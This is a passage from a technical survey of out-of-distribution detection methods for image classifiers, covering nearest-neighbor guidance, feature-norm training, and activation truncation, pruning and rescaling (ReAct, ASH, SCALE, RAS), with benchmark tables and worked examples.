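| NNGuide, E(x) · G(x) | 27.81% |

G(x) uses the energy scores of the training images but only the direction of the test image's feature vector. It lowers FPR95 by 12.4 points compared with k-NN. Multiplying G(x) by the test image's energy, the only step that uses the length of that vector, lowers FPR95 by another 2.5 points. Most of the improvement thus comes from choosing and weighting neighbors better.

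Length looks more useful if the steps are taken in the other order. Multiplying by the test image's energy before weighting the neighbors lowers FPR95 by 7.7 points, from 43.96% to 36.23%. The effects of weighting and energy overlap, so no single figure measures the contribution of length. Even the 7.7 points are an uncertain measure, because energy also depends on direction.

#### Results on 44 networks

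The wider test in *Mahalanobis++* (2025) confirms that NNGuide improves on k-NN, but by an average of about 4 points, compared with 8 to 20 points in the original experiments. NNGuide's FPR95 averages 44.8% over the 44 ImageNet classifiers, compared with 48.9% for k-NN and 53.0% for energy.

NNGuide has a lower average FPR95 than k-NN on 41 of the 44 networks. The three exceptions are two DeiT3 transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K and an MLP-Mixer. Energy has an FPR95 above 80% on all three, which fits Park, Jung and Teoh's warning that NNGuide may not work when the classifier's score is poor. But NNGuide can still improve on k-NN when that score is poor. On the ordinary ResNet-50, energy is no better than chance, with an FPR95 of 95.9%, while NNGuide has 64.1% and k-NN has 67.8%.

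Harder test sets probably explain part of the smaller gain. *Mahalanobis++* includes a SupCon ResNet-50 with 78.7% accuracy, which may well be the same network as the ResNet-50 in the original experiments (78.73%). The improvement over k-NN was 14.9 points in the original tests and 5.1 points in the later ones, which replaced SUN and Places with the near-OOD sets NINCO and SSB-hard.

Results for individual test sets show where the guidance helps. These are the FPR95 values on SwinV2-B, the transformer whose feature norms vary so much:

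| Score | NINCO | SSB-hard | Textures | OpenImages-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.3% | 47.8% | 50.9% | 26.3% | 13.9% |
| k-NN | 57.2% | 82.3% | 35.4% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| NNGuide | 42.7% | 72.5% | 33.0% | 12.3% | 3.5% |

On the three far-OOD sets, NNGuide does better than either energy or k-NN alone. On NINCO and SSB-hard it does worse than energy alone, by almost 25 points on SSB-hard. It also does worse than energy on SSB-hard with the other two networks that have published results for each test set, ConvNeXtV2-B and a DeiT3-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On NINCO it does slightly worse than energy with ConvNeXtV2-B and better with DeiT3-B. This weakens the claim that guidance keeps the classifier's ability to detect OOD images near the training categories. When k-NN detects such images poorly, multiplying energy by similarity can make the combined score worse at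 detecting them too.

NNGuide also does worse than the normalized Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use length and has an average FPR95 of 34.9%. NNGuide has the lower FPR95 on only two of the 44 networks, the SupCon ResNet-50 (41.9% against 44.5%) and a large CLIP-based transformer, where the two scores are almost tied. So accounting for covariance and class means usually improves on k-NN more than adding energy does.

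### Normalizing during training but not when scoring

The designs so far take whatever length information the network happens to provide. The fourth changes training to make the length more informative. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, insert L2 normalization between the feature vector z and the final layer, and train with cross-entropy as usual. During training and testing, the classifier sees only

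ẑ = z / ‖z‖₂.

The direction of z determines the predicted class, and its length just before this step, ‖z‖₂, is the OOD score. A small norm suggests that the input is OOD and that the prediction should not be trusted. The method needs no reference set and adds two lines of code.

#### Why this might make the norm informative

Haas and colleagues base their argument on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in cross-entropy training. Feature vectors of the same class converge to a single point, and the class means become equally long and equally spaced in angle. If all classes end up with the same length, a feature vector's length carries little information about an individual image. Normalization gives the final layer vectors of equal length from the start, so the network doesn't have to learn features of equal length.

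The second part of the argument explains how the norms grow. Because the loss depends only on the direction of z, making z longer leaves the loss unchanged, and the gradient with respect to z has no component along z. A small step Δ that follows this gradient is perpendicular to z, so the new length is

√(‖z‖² + ‖Δ‖²),

which is always greater than the old one. A vector of norm 10 that takes a hundred perpendicular steps of length 1 ends up with a norm of √200, or about 14.1. This also offers a better explanation for the long ID vectors in CSI, whose loss likewise ignores length.

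This picture is only approximate, because training changes the weights rather than the feature vectors, and one update affects many images. Haas and colleagues argue that the norm is useful because of this shared effect. Updates tend to strengthen patterns found in many training images, so images with those patterns should get the longest vectors.

Haas and colleagues tested this by grouping CIFAR-10 training images by final norm and adding up how far their feature vectors moved from one epoch to the next. The images with the largest norms had moved the most. Without normalization, all groups had moved about equally by the end of training. However, the measure uses squared differences between feature vectors, which can be larger simply because the vectors are longer. The experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, and they leave the causal question open.

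#### Results with the norm as the score

These are the FPR95 values when the norm is the only score, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without normalization. The OOD images come from SVHN (house numbers), which looks very different from the training data, and CIFAR-100, which looks similar.

| Network | SVHN, without | SVHN, with | CIFAR-100, without | CIFAR-100, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
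| ResNet-18 | 76.6% | 14.8% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 7.8% | 66.1% | 49.3% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 28.5% | 63.1% | 59.1% |
| Compact transformer | 85.7% | 62.9% | 75.9% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.3% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 68.2% |

Normalization helped in all ten comparisons, though on CIFAR-100 the detector still accepted about half or more of the OOD images. Training the ResNet-50 for longer didn't make the norm a better score. Its FPR95 on SVHN rose from 7.8% at 100 epochs to 24.8% at 350.

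The method did less well when the ID data was TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With a ResNet-18, FPR95 on SVHN fell from 90.2% to 51.3%, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 88.8% to 91.3%. Classification accuracy also fell, from 46.5% to 39.9%. Haas and colleagues describe the method as intended for small datasets, so it is not yet an alternative to the ImageNet detectors above.

#### T2FNorm

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues independently developed nearly the same training method in *T2FNorm*. They also rescale the normalized vector to a fixed length, 10 by default, before it enters the final layer. The larger difference is in the score. They pass the unnormalized features through the final layer and compute a standard score, such as MSP or energy, instead of using the norm directly. The class prediction still uses normalized features.

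With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average norm was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images, a ratio of 6.0. With ordinary training, the averages were 6.16 and 5.43, a ratio of 1.1. Average FPR95 over the OOD test sets fell from 53.4% to 19.7% with MSP and from 37.7% to 17.9% with energy, while accuracy stayed at about 95%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 with MSP fell less, from 78.9% to 68.2%.

Regmi and colleagues then kept the normalization on while scoring, and the same network's FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.66%, not far below the 53.4% of ordinary training. The only difference was whether the score could use the length, so most of the improvement from this kind of training depends on keeping the length at test time.

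The small norms in this experiment complicate the explanation based on growth. Normalized training made vectors longer in the networks of Haas and colleagues, but here it made them much shorter for both ID and OOD images. Regmi and colleagues trained with weight decay, which counteracts growth and may explain the difference. They emphasize the near absence of activation for OOD images rather than the growth of ID vectors. Either effect would increase the ratio of ID to OOD norms.

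Both versions make the norm informative in the networks where L2 normalization looks most natural, so a k-NN detector that normalizes the features and keeps only the distance would discard the signal that the training was designed to create.

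## What truncating high activations does to a classifier's scores

L2 normalization divides every activation in a feature vector by the same number, whereas activation truncation changes only the largest ones. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced truncation to improve scores computed from a classifier's logits, such as the energy score, and most tests of truncation still use those scores.

### Capping the activations

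Sun, Guo and Li compared the penultimate-layer activations of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images, which are in-distribution, and iNaturalist images, which are out-of-distribution. The average activation was nearly the same in every unit for ImageNet images, but it varied much more between units for iNaturalist images, and some units had sharp peaks. If such a unit has a large positive weight for some class, the peak raises that class's logit and makes the prediction overconfident.

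ReAct limits this effect in three steps.

1. Collect the activations of ID images and take a high percentile of them, such as the 90th, as the cutoff c. The same cutoff applies to every unit.
2. Replace every activation of the test image above c with c. A feature vector h becomes min(h, c).
3. Compute the logits from the truncated vector with the classifier's original weights, and compute the OOD score from these logits.

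Suppose a unit has an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 for the class "stone wall", so it contributes 3.0 to that logit. Truncating activations at c = 1 reduces the contribution to 0.5. If the unit's weight for another class is −0.5, its contribution to that logit rises from −3.0 to −0.5, so truncation doesn't lower every logit. A unit with an activation of 0.4 is below the threshold and contributes the same as before.

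Truncation can change the predicted class as well as the score. To avoid changing the class, a system can use the truncated activations only for detection and the original ones for classification.

### How the cutoff affects detection

Sun, Guo and Li tried seven truncation percentiles with the energy score on the ResNet-50. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over the four usual test sets, and accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when it also uses the truncated activations.

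| Percentile | Cutoff c | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | none | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% | 1.22% |

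Truncating at the 90th percentile works best, and caps about 205 of the 2,048 activations in an average ID image. Capping only the top 1% gives half of the improvement. At the 65th percentile, detection is worse than without truncation, probably because the cutoff removes differences that the network uses to tell its classes apart. Classification accuracy also drops by 8 points there.

Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile using images of random Gaussian noise instead of real OOD images. The noise images also cause very high activations in this network.

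FPR95 fell by 31 to 35 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, but by only 6 points on Textures. The improvement also depended on the network and the ID data. With MobileNet-v2, a small ImageNet classifier, average FPR95 fell from 62.39% to 45.02%. With a ResNet-18, it fell from 71.93% to 59.61% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, but only from 35.60% to 32.91% when CIFAR-10 was.

The effect of truncation also depends on the layer. Truncating the output of any of the first three blocks of the ImageNet ResNet-50 gave an FPR95 between 63.87% and 84.83%, worse than no truncation. Sun, Guo and Li explain that early layers respond to simple patterns that ID and OOD images share.

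### The argument from skewed activations

To explain why truncation should lower OOD scores more than ID scores, Sun, Guo and Li model each ID activation as a draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero as in a ReLU network. Truncation at c lowers the average activation by

σφ(a) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal.

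The model for OOD activations adds a skewness parameter ε. A negative ε stretches the part of the distribution above μ by a factor of 1 − ε and so makes very high activations more common. The average reduction becomes

(1 − ε)²σφ(a) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ).

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, truncating at c = 1 lowers the average ID activation by 0.042. With a skew of ε = −0.4, it lowers the average OOD activation by 0.137, more than three times as much. Without skew, doubling σ to 1 also increases the reduction, to 0.198.

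If truncation lowers every OOD activation by an average of δ more than it lowers ID activations, it lowers each OOD logit by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. The OOD logits therefore fall further only if these sums are positive. Sun, Guo and Li assume that they are, because adding a constant to all the weights can make the sums positive without changing the predicted probabilities.

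Adding a constant k to every weight in the final layer raises every logit by k times the sum of the activations. This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by the same amount as the logits. In a ReLU network, the sum of the activations is the L1 norm of the feature vector, so the change adds k times that norm to the energy score. Sun, Guo and Li report that adding such a constant improves detection, which may be because the norm is informative on its own.

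### Is batch normalization the cause?

The model assumes that OOD activations are skewed but doesn't explain why. Sun, Guo and Li suggest batch normalization as one plausible cause. At test time, batch normalization uses means and standard deviations from the training images, which may not suit OOD images.

Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, and its average value on some kind of OOD image is 3. Batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the average becomes (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4 before a learned scale and shift are applied. If the statistics were computed from the OOD images themselves, the average would be 0.

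Sun, Guo and Li tested the idea by replacing the stored statistics with those of a batch of OOD images. The peaks disappeared, and AUROC rose from 89.95% to 99.59% on iNaturalist (96.22% for ReAct) and from 85.99% to 91.43% on Textures (89.80% for ReAct).

The experiment supports the explanation but may exaggerate its importance. It applies one set of statistics to OOD images and another to ID images, which could itself help separate the two groups. It also requires knowing in advance which images are OOD, so it can't serve as a detector.

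Batch normalization can't be the only cause, because networks trained with group normalization or weight normalization also have irregular OOD activations. Group normalization computes its statistics from the test image itself, so it has no stored statistics that could mismatch the image. Weight normalization rescales the weights instead of the activations. ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% on a network with group normalization, and from 50.34% to 26.80% on one with weight normalization.

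### How a short vector can contain large spikes

In many networks, OOD images have shorter feature vectors than in-distribution images. They can still cause unusually high activations, because a vector with a few high activations can be short if its other activations are low.

Suppose an ID vector has 100 units at 0.5, which gives an L2 norm of 5. An OOD vector has 95 units at 0.2 and five at 1.8. Its norm is

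√(95 × 0.2² + 5 × 1.8²) = √20 ≈ 4.47.

The OOD vector is shorter even though its largest activations are more than three times as high as any in the ID vector. The L1 norms differ more, at 50 for the ID vector and 28 for the OOD vector.

The spikes can still give the OOD image a larger logit than the ID image, even though the OOD vector is shorter. Suppose the ID image's class has a weight of 0.4 on each of 20 active units and zero on the rest. Its logit is 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.0. If another class has a weight of 0.5 on each of the five spiking units and zero on the rest, its logit for the OOD image is 5 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 4.5. Truncation at c = 1 lowers the OOD logit to 2.5 and leaves the ID logit at 4.0.

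Truncation also shortens the OOD vector from 4.47 to 2.97, while the ID vector's norm stays at 5. In this example, truncation increases the difference in their lengths, whereas L2 normalization would remove it.

The ResNet-18 in *DAVIS*, where ID images had the higher average activation in most units, could fit this pattern if the OOD spikes occur in the other units. The theoretical model behind ReAct fits the pattern less well because it uses the same μ for ID and OOD activations, so positive skew can only raise the OOD average. With the values used above, the average activation before truncation is 0.54 for ID images and 0.82 for OOD images, which would give OOD vectors the larger L1 norm. For the model to produce short vectors with spikes, OOD activations would need a lower μ as well as skew.

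### ReAct on 44 networks

*Mahalanobis++* tested ReAct more widely and found a much smaller benefit. Over the 44 ImageNet classifiers, truncation lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 53.0% to 51.0%. It lowered FPR95 on 32 networks and raised it on 12.

| Network | Energy | Energy with ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 74.2% | 57.4% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 35.5% | 30.9% |
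| ResNet-50, SupCon | 47.3% | 42.1% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 33.7% | 36.0% |
| DeiT3-L, trained only on ImageNet-1K | 80.5% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.1% | 99.5% |

ReAct's average improvement is 2.0 points, but it would be 3.0 without the three ordinary ResNets. With truncation, all three do worse than random scoring. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a similar failure on NINCO with a ResNet-50.

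ReAct's greatest early success was also on ResNet-50, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. The networks differ in their training. The ResNets in *Mahalanobis++* use newer weights from the torchvision library, and its ResNet-50 is more accurate than the one Sun, Guo and Li used (80.9% against 75.08%). The SupCon ResNet-50 also benefits from truncation.

The newer weights might also rely on a few very high activations to recognize ID images, in which case truncation would lower both ID and OOD scores. Measuring how much truncation removes from each group would test this.

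The two studies also used different cutoffs. Müller and Hein truncated only the top 1% of training activations, while Sun, Guo and Li truncated the top 10%. On the older ResNet-50, truncating the top 1% gave about half of the full improvement, so a lower cutoff might have raised the average benefit in the wider test. A lower cutoff seems unlikely to help the three ResNets, since truncating even the top 1% did them so much harm.

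Harder test sets also account for some of the difference. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ReAct on the ResNet-50 supplied with the OpenOOD benchmark, using the same five OOD sets as *Mahalanobis++*. ReAct lowered average FPR95 from 50.46% to 42.46%, a clear improvement but less than a third of the 27-point reduction in the original experiments.

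### ASH: pruning low activations and raising high ones

A later method does nearly the opposite of ReAct and also works well on the older ResNet-50. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set most of an image's activations to zero and keep only the highest. They call the method ASH, for activation shaping, and test three versions:

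- ASH-P prunes, which means that it sets the low activations to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
- ASH-B prunes and then gives all the remaining activations the same value, chosen so that their sum equals the original sum.
- ASH-S prunes and then multiplies the remaining activations by e^r, where r is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those it keeps.

ASH sets its threshold separately for each image, so it needs no training data. For ImageNet, Djurisic and colleagues removed the lowest 60% of activations for ASH-P, 65% for ASH-B and 90% for ASH-S. They used the energy score and the same four test sets as the ReAct experiments. These are the average FPR95 values:

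| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41% | 62.39% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 45.02% |
| ASH-P | 50.32% | 57.15% |
| ASH-B | 22.73% | 35.66% |
| ASH-S | 22.80% | 38.67% |

On the ResNet-50, ASH-S has a lower average FPR95 than ReAct because of its results on iNaturalist (11.49% against 20.38%) and Textures (11.93% against 47.30%). ReAct does better on SUN (24.20% against 27.98%) and Places (33.85% against 39.78%).

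Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the activations that survived pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10. When they kept the top 35%, average FPR95 was 45.37%, well below the 58.41% of ordinary energy. Knowing which units survive is therefore useful even without their exact activations. When they kept only the top 10%, FPR95 was 59.35%, slightly worse than ordinary energy.

Adding ReAct to ASH-S made detection worse on ImageNet, where FPR95 rose from 22.80% to 24.88%, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two methods probably correct some of the same errors, even though ReAct lowers high activations and ASH-S raises them.

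### SCALE: rescaling without pruning

ASH-S sets some activations to zero and multiplies the rest by a factor e^r. Djurisic and colleagues did not establish why these two steps work. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested them separately in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*. Their method, SCALE, computes the same factor as ASH-S but multiplies all the activations by it and sets none to zero.

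The factor depends on how evenly an image's activation is spread over its units. Suppose the highest activations make up 40% of the total for an ID image and 50% for an OOD image. Then r is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the ID image and 1/0.5 = 2.0 for the OOD image, so the factor e^r is 12.2 for the ID image and 7.4 for the OOD image. If both images start with a largest logit of 4 and the biases are zero, SCALE raises the ID logit to 48.7 and the OOD logit to 29.6.

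This also explains how ASH and ReAct could both help on the same network. In the earlier example, the five largest activations make up 32% of the OOD vector's total but 5% of the ID vector's. ReAct reduces these large activations, while SCALE scales up the vectors that contain them by less.

Xu and colleagues derive a condition under which rescaling should help. They model ID and OOD activations as Gaussians with negative values replaced by zero. If the ratio μ/σ is higher for ID images, then for a range of percentiles the highest activations make up a smaller share of the ID total than of the OOD total. Pruning the lower activations therefore removes a larger share of the total from ID images, which should hurt detection. Rescaling should help because it multiplies ID activations by a larger factor than OOD activations.

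#### Which step produces ASH's gains?

In the ImageNet experiments of Xu and colleagues, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without rescaling. With rescaling alone, AUROC rose as they increased the percentile used to compute r, up to the 85th. ASH, which combines pruning and rescaling, scored between the two. They also report that SCALE outperformed ASH-S on every dataset and architecture they tested.

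Other results contradict the claim that pruning hurts. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone raised AUROC on the ResNet-50 from 86.17% to 89.04%. Guglielmo and Masana found that it raised AUROC on the OpenOOD ResNet-50 from 84.03% to 85.44%.

The results are more consistent for rescaling. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone lowered FPR95 by 8.1 points and that ASH-S, which also rescales, lowered it by another 27.5 points, although the two versions pruned different amounts. Guglielmo and Masana measured an FPR95 of 35.05% with ASH-S and 34.02% with SCALE, which rescales without pruning. Rescaling appears to produce most of ASH's gain on this architecture, and pruning seems unnecessary once the activations have been rescaled.

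Another advantage of SCALE over pruning and truncation is that it barely affects the predicted class. Xu and colleagues state that it preserves the order of the logits, but this is strictly true only if all classes have the same bias, because SCALE multiplies the activations and not the biases.

### Where activation shaping fails

The condition behind SCALE often fails. Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in the four main setups of the OpenOOD benchmark and found that it was higher for OOD images in three of them. They also compared the methods on several architectures, using tuned settings for the existing methods. These are some of their average FPR95 values:

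| Network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 48.24% | 51.12% | 52.55% | 77.47% | 71.77% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 50.46% | 42.46% | 46.04% | 35.05% | 34.02% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (ImageNet) | 72.29% | 49.01% | 80.79% | 81.21% | 79.70% |
| ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet) | 93.29% | 64.06% | 99.80% | 99.67% | 76.53% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 88.48% | 66.15% | 98.74% | 98.71% | 89.52% |

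ASH-S and SCALE are the best of these methods on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the worst on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. ReAct is less effective than either on the ResNet-50 but improves on the energy score for all four ImageNet networks.

#### Negative activations

Guglielmo and Masana attribute the failures on newer architectures to negative activations. A ResNet's penultimate activations can't be negative, but those of ConvNeXt networks and vision transformers can. They list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, eight of which can have negative activations.

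Negative values can make r meaningless. Suppose an image has activations of 3, 1, −2 and −3, and the method keeps the top half. All four sum to −1 and the top two sum to 4, so r is −0.25. The scaling factor e^r is then 0.78, which shrinks the activations when it should amplify them.

Pruning probably causes most of the damage from ASH-S on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16. ASH-P prunes without using r and does just as badly on both networks, so r can't be the whole explanation. SCALE uses r without pruning and does much better than ASH-S on ConvNeXt-B, where it even improves on energy. Pruning sets the negative activations to zero, but a strongly negative activation can be evidence for a class with a negative weight on that unit.

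*Mahalanobis++* reports an average FPR95 of 90.7% for ASH-S over the 44 networks. On 25 of them, the FPR95 is above the 95% expected from random scoring. ASH-S improves on energy for only five networks. Four are the ResNets, including the three on which ReAct fails. On the SupCon ResNet-50, its FPR95 of 40.6% is the lowest of all the detectors tested.

Negative activations are less of a problem for ReAct because it only caps high values and doesn't compute a ratio. But it can leave errors caused by negative values uncorrected. For example, a unit with an activation of −6 and a weight of −0.5 adds 3.0 to a logit, and ReAct doesn't change that contribution.

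#### Conflicting results for the same architecture

*DAVIS* also tested these methods on two newer architectures, using five far-OOD sets. On one, a Swin-B transformer, average FPR95 fell from 78.48% with energy to 59.40% with ReAct, but rose to 99.45% with ASH-S and 97.57% with SCALE. This is the usual pattern, and SCALE fails here even though it does not prune activations.

On ConvNeXt-B, though, the four methods had FPR95 values of 50.31%, 51.60%, 54.45% and 48.97%, so none of them changed the result much. Guglielmo and Masana measured 99.67% for ASH-S and 93.29% for energy on a network with the same name. *DAVIS* leaves near-OOD sets out of these averages, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The experiments may use different weights or take features from different points in the network. An architecture's name is therefore not enough to predict whether activation shaping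 will help.

### Changing low and high activations together

ReAct only caps high activations, while ASH-P only prunes low ones. Variational rectified activation (VRA) in effect combines the two by suppressing both unusually low and unusually high values.

Guglielmo and Masana's ranked activation shift (RAS) goes further and replaces every activation. It sorts the activations of each ID training image and averages the sorted lists, which gives a typical largest value, a typical second-largest value and so on. It then replaces each activation of a test image with the typical value for its rank. If the typical values are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, a test vector of (0.1, 6, 0, 0.3) becomes (0.5, 2, 0, 1). The method has no cutoff to tune and works with negative activations.

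This removes spikes and all differences in norm, because every modified vector contains the same values in a different order. The logits can therefore depend only on the rank order of the image's activations. RAS still had the lowest FPR95 on four of the five networks in the table above, with 40.16% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, 46.87% on EfficientNet-B0, 45.29% on ConvNeXt-B and 55.19% on ViT-B/16.

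Guglielmo and Masana found that lowering activations and raising them each improved detection on its own, so capping spikes provides only part of the benefit on these networks. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, however, RAS had an FPR95 of 40.92%, about 7 points worse than SCALE. RAS discards the differences in spread that SCALE uses to compute its scaling factor, and those differences are probably useful on that network.

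## Truncation before the nearest-neighbor distance, and where the gains come from

A detector can also truncate activations before it measures the nearest-neighbor distance. Sun and colleagues added this step to normalized k-NN on their SupCon ImageNet network. Average FPR95 over the four usual test sets fell from 38.47% to 26.45%, a relative drop of 31%, and AUROC rose from 90.91% to 93.76%. Like the original work on ReAct, they explain the gain by saying that truncation suppresses the spikes that OOD images cause in some units.

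However, that argument is about logits, and a spike can have the opposite effect on a distance. Sun and colleagues also leave out details that affect how to interpret their published result: the cutoff, whether they truncated the reference set as well as the test images, and whether they truncated before normalizing. Sun's 2023 dissertation repeats the result without these details. The readme of the official code, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, describes demos for ImageNet and CIFAR but does not mention truncation.

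### Why rescaling cannot help normalized k-NN

Multiplying a feature vector h by a positive number α leaves its normalized form unchanged:

αh / ‖αh‖ = αh / (α‖h‖) = h / ‖h‖.

For example, normalization turns both (4, 1, 1, 0) and (8, 2, 2, 0) into (0.94, 0.24, 0.24, 0). SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by the same factor, so it would not change any normalized k-NN distance. ASH-S and ASH-P would give identical distances if they pruned the same activations, because they differ only in the factor that ASH-S applies afterwards. Large gains from rescaling with the energy score are therefore not evidence that rescaling would improve normalized k-NN.

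Truncation lowers some activations and leaves others unchanged, which changes the feature vector's direction. If Sun and colleagues truncated before normalizing, their 12-point gain must come entirely from these changes in direction, because normalization removes differences in length.

Rescaling can still help after the distance is computed. *Catalyst* multiplies a detector's score by a factor computed from the mean, standard deviation and maximum activation of each channel before average pooling, and it reports gains for k-NN. Because the factor differs between images, it can change how the detector ranks them, whereas normalization would cancel the same factor if it were applied to the feature vectors. The method uses high activations as evidence, while truncation removes them. Since the paper defines k-NN on raw distances, its gains may not carry over to the normalized version.

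#### Which operation comes first

Truncating at c = 1 after normalization would do nothing, because no component of a unit-length vector can exceed 1. If all 2,048 activations of a ResNet-50 were equal, each would be 0.022 after normalization. A detector that truncates after normalizing therefore needs a much lower cutoff, and the truncated vectors are shorter than unit length unless it normalizes them again. Sun and colleagues probably truncated before normalizing, since ReAct takes its cutoff from the original activations.

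Truncating activations at the usual cutoff, the 90th percentile, can considerably change the direction of a feature vector. In the original ReAct experiments on a ResNet-50, the 80th, 90th and 99th percentiles of the activations were 0.72, 1.00 and 2.25. An exponential distribution with a mean of 0.45 has similar percentiles (0.72, 1.04 and 2.07). If one image's activations followed this distribution, the largest 10% would account for about 60% of the vector's squared length. Capping them at the 90th percentile would reduce that share to about 40% and rotate the vector by about 16 degrees. The cosine similarity between two images depends on products of their activations, so without truncation a small number of units can largely determine which training images are nearest neighbors.

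#### How length can affect the normalized distance

Truncation also makes the normalized distance depend partly on vector length. The vectors (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0) and (4, 1, 1, 0) point in the same direction, so the normalized distance between them is zero. Truncation at c = 1 leaves the first vector unchanged but turns the second into (1, 1, 1, 0), and the normalized distance becomes 0.61. A fixed cutoff flattens long vectors more than short ones, and a very long vector keeps only the pattern of which units are active.

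This could help on a network where ID images have longer vectors. Truncation would flatten both the reference vectors and the ID test vectors but change short OOD vectors less, leaving them farther from the reference set. The 12-point gain could therefore come partly from vector length, even though the detector compares only directions.

### When a spike hides an outlier

Suppose the reference set contains the vector (4, 1, 1, 0), and an OOD image produces (4, 0, 0, 1). Both vectors have a spike in the first unit but share no other active units. The spike dominates the comparison, so after normalization, the distance between them is only 0.41. An ID image produces (1.2, 1, 1, 0), which has the same three active units as the reference vector but no spike. Its distance is 0.52, so the detector ranks the OOD image as more ID-like.

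Truncating at c = 1 corrects the order. The reference vector and the ID vector both become (1, 1, 1, 0), while the OOD vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The OOD distance rises from 0.41 to 1.09, and the ID distance falls to zero. The size of the change depends on which vectors the detector truncates:

| Vectors truncated at c = 1 | ID distance | OOD distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Test vectors only | 0.61 | 0.82 |
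| Reference vector only | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.00 | 1.09 |

All three kinds of truncation correct the order here, but truncating only the test vectors also moves the ID vector away from the reference vector. The reference vector still has its spike, but truncation has removed the ID vector's slightly higher activation in that unit.

### When a spike exposes an outlier

Suppose the reference vector is (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and the OOD vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4). The spike is in the unit where the reference vector is lowest, so the two vectors point in very different directions and the distance is 1.03. Truncation at c = 1 changes the OOD vector to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1) and does not affect the reference vector. The distance falls to 0.57, which makes the outlier harder to detect.

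The difference between the two examples is whether the training data have the same spike. As a spike in unit j grows, the cosine similarity between the test vector and a reference vector v approaches

vⱼ / ‖v‖,

which is the share of v's length that lies along unit j. If this share is large, the spike pulls the test vector toward v. If v spreads its activation evenly over 2,048 units, the share is 0.022 and the normalized distance approaches 1.40, almost the maximum of 1.41 for vectors without negative values.

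ReAct's argument does not apply directly to distances. With the energy score, lower logits always make an image look more like an outlier, but lowering a spike does not consistently raise or lower the distance. Spikes that occur only in OOD images should help k-NN, so removing them should make detection worse.

One possible reason truncation helped Sun and colleagues is that ID images have spikes too. ReAct's plots show the average activation of each unit, and these averages can be nearly equal even if individual images have high activations in different units. Two images of the same class might then be far apart because a distinctive object part strongly activates a unit in only one of them. Capping both vectors would bring them closer together.

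Smaller ID distances can lower FPR95 even if OOD distances stay the same. If the largest ID distances shrink, the detector's cutoff falls and more OOD images exceed it. Sun and colleagues do not report how truncation changed the ID and OOD distances separately, so their result could come from a change in either or both.

### A much smaller gain in a second test

Park, Jung and Teoh, who developed NNGuide, also combined ReAct with k-NN on a ResNet-50. Over the same four test sets, they measured an average FPR95 of 42.42% and an average AUROC of 89.46%, much worse than the 26.45% and 93.76% of Sun and colleagues. Yet according to the supplement to *Nearest Neighbor Guidance* (2023), they took the network from the pre-trained models released with the k-NN code.

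In their work on NNGuide, Park, Jung and Teoh report k-NN without truncation only as an average over five test sets, which can't be compared directly. The table therefore takes the results without truncation from Park and colleagues, who tested a SupCon ResNet-50 on the four sets in their work on feature norms. The results with truncation come from the work on NNGuide. The two networks are probably the same, since both classify ImageNet with 78.73% accuracy and have very similar results with the energy score.

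| Score | FPR95, no truncation | FPR95, truncation | AUROC, no truncation | AUROC, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
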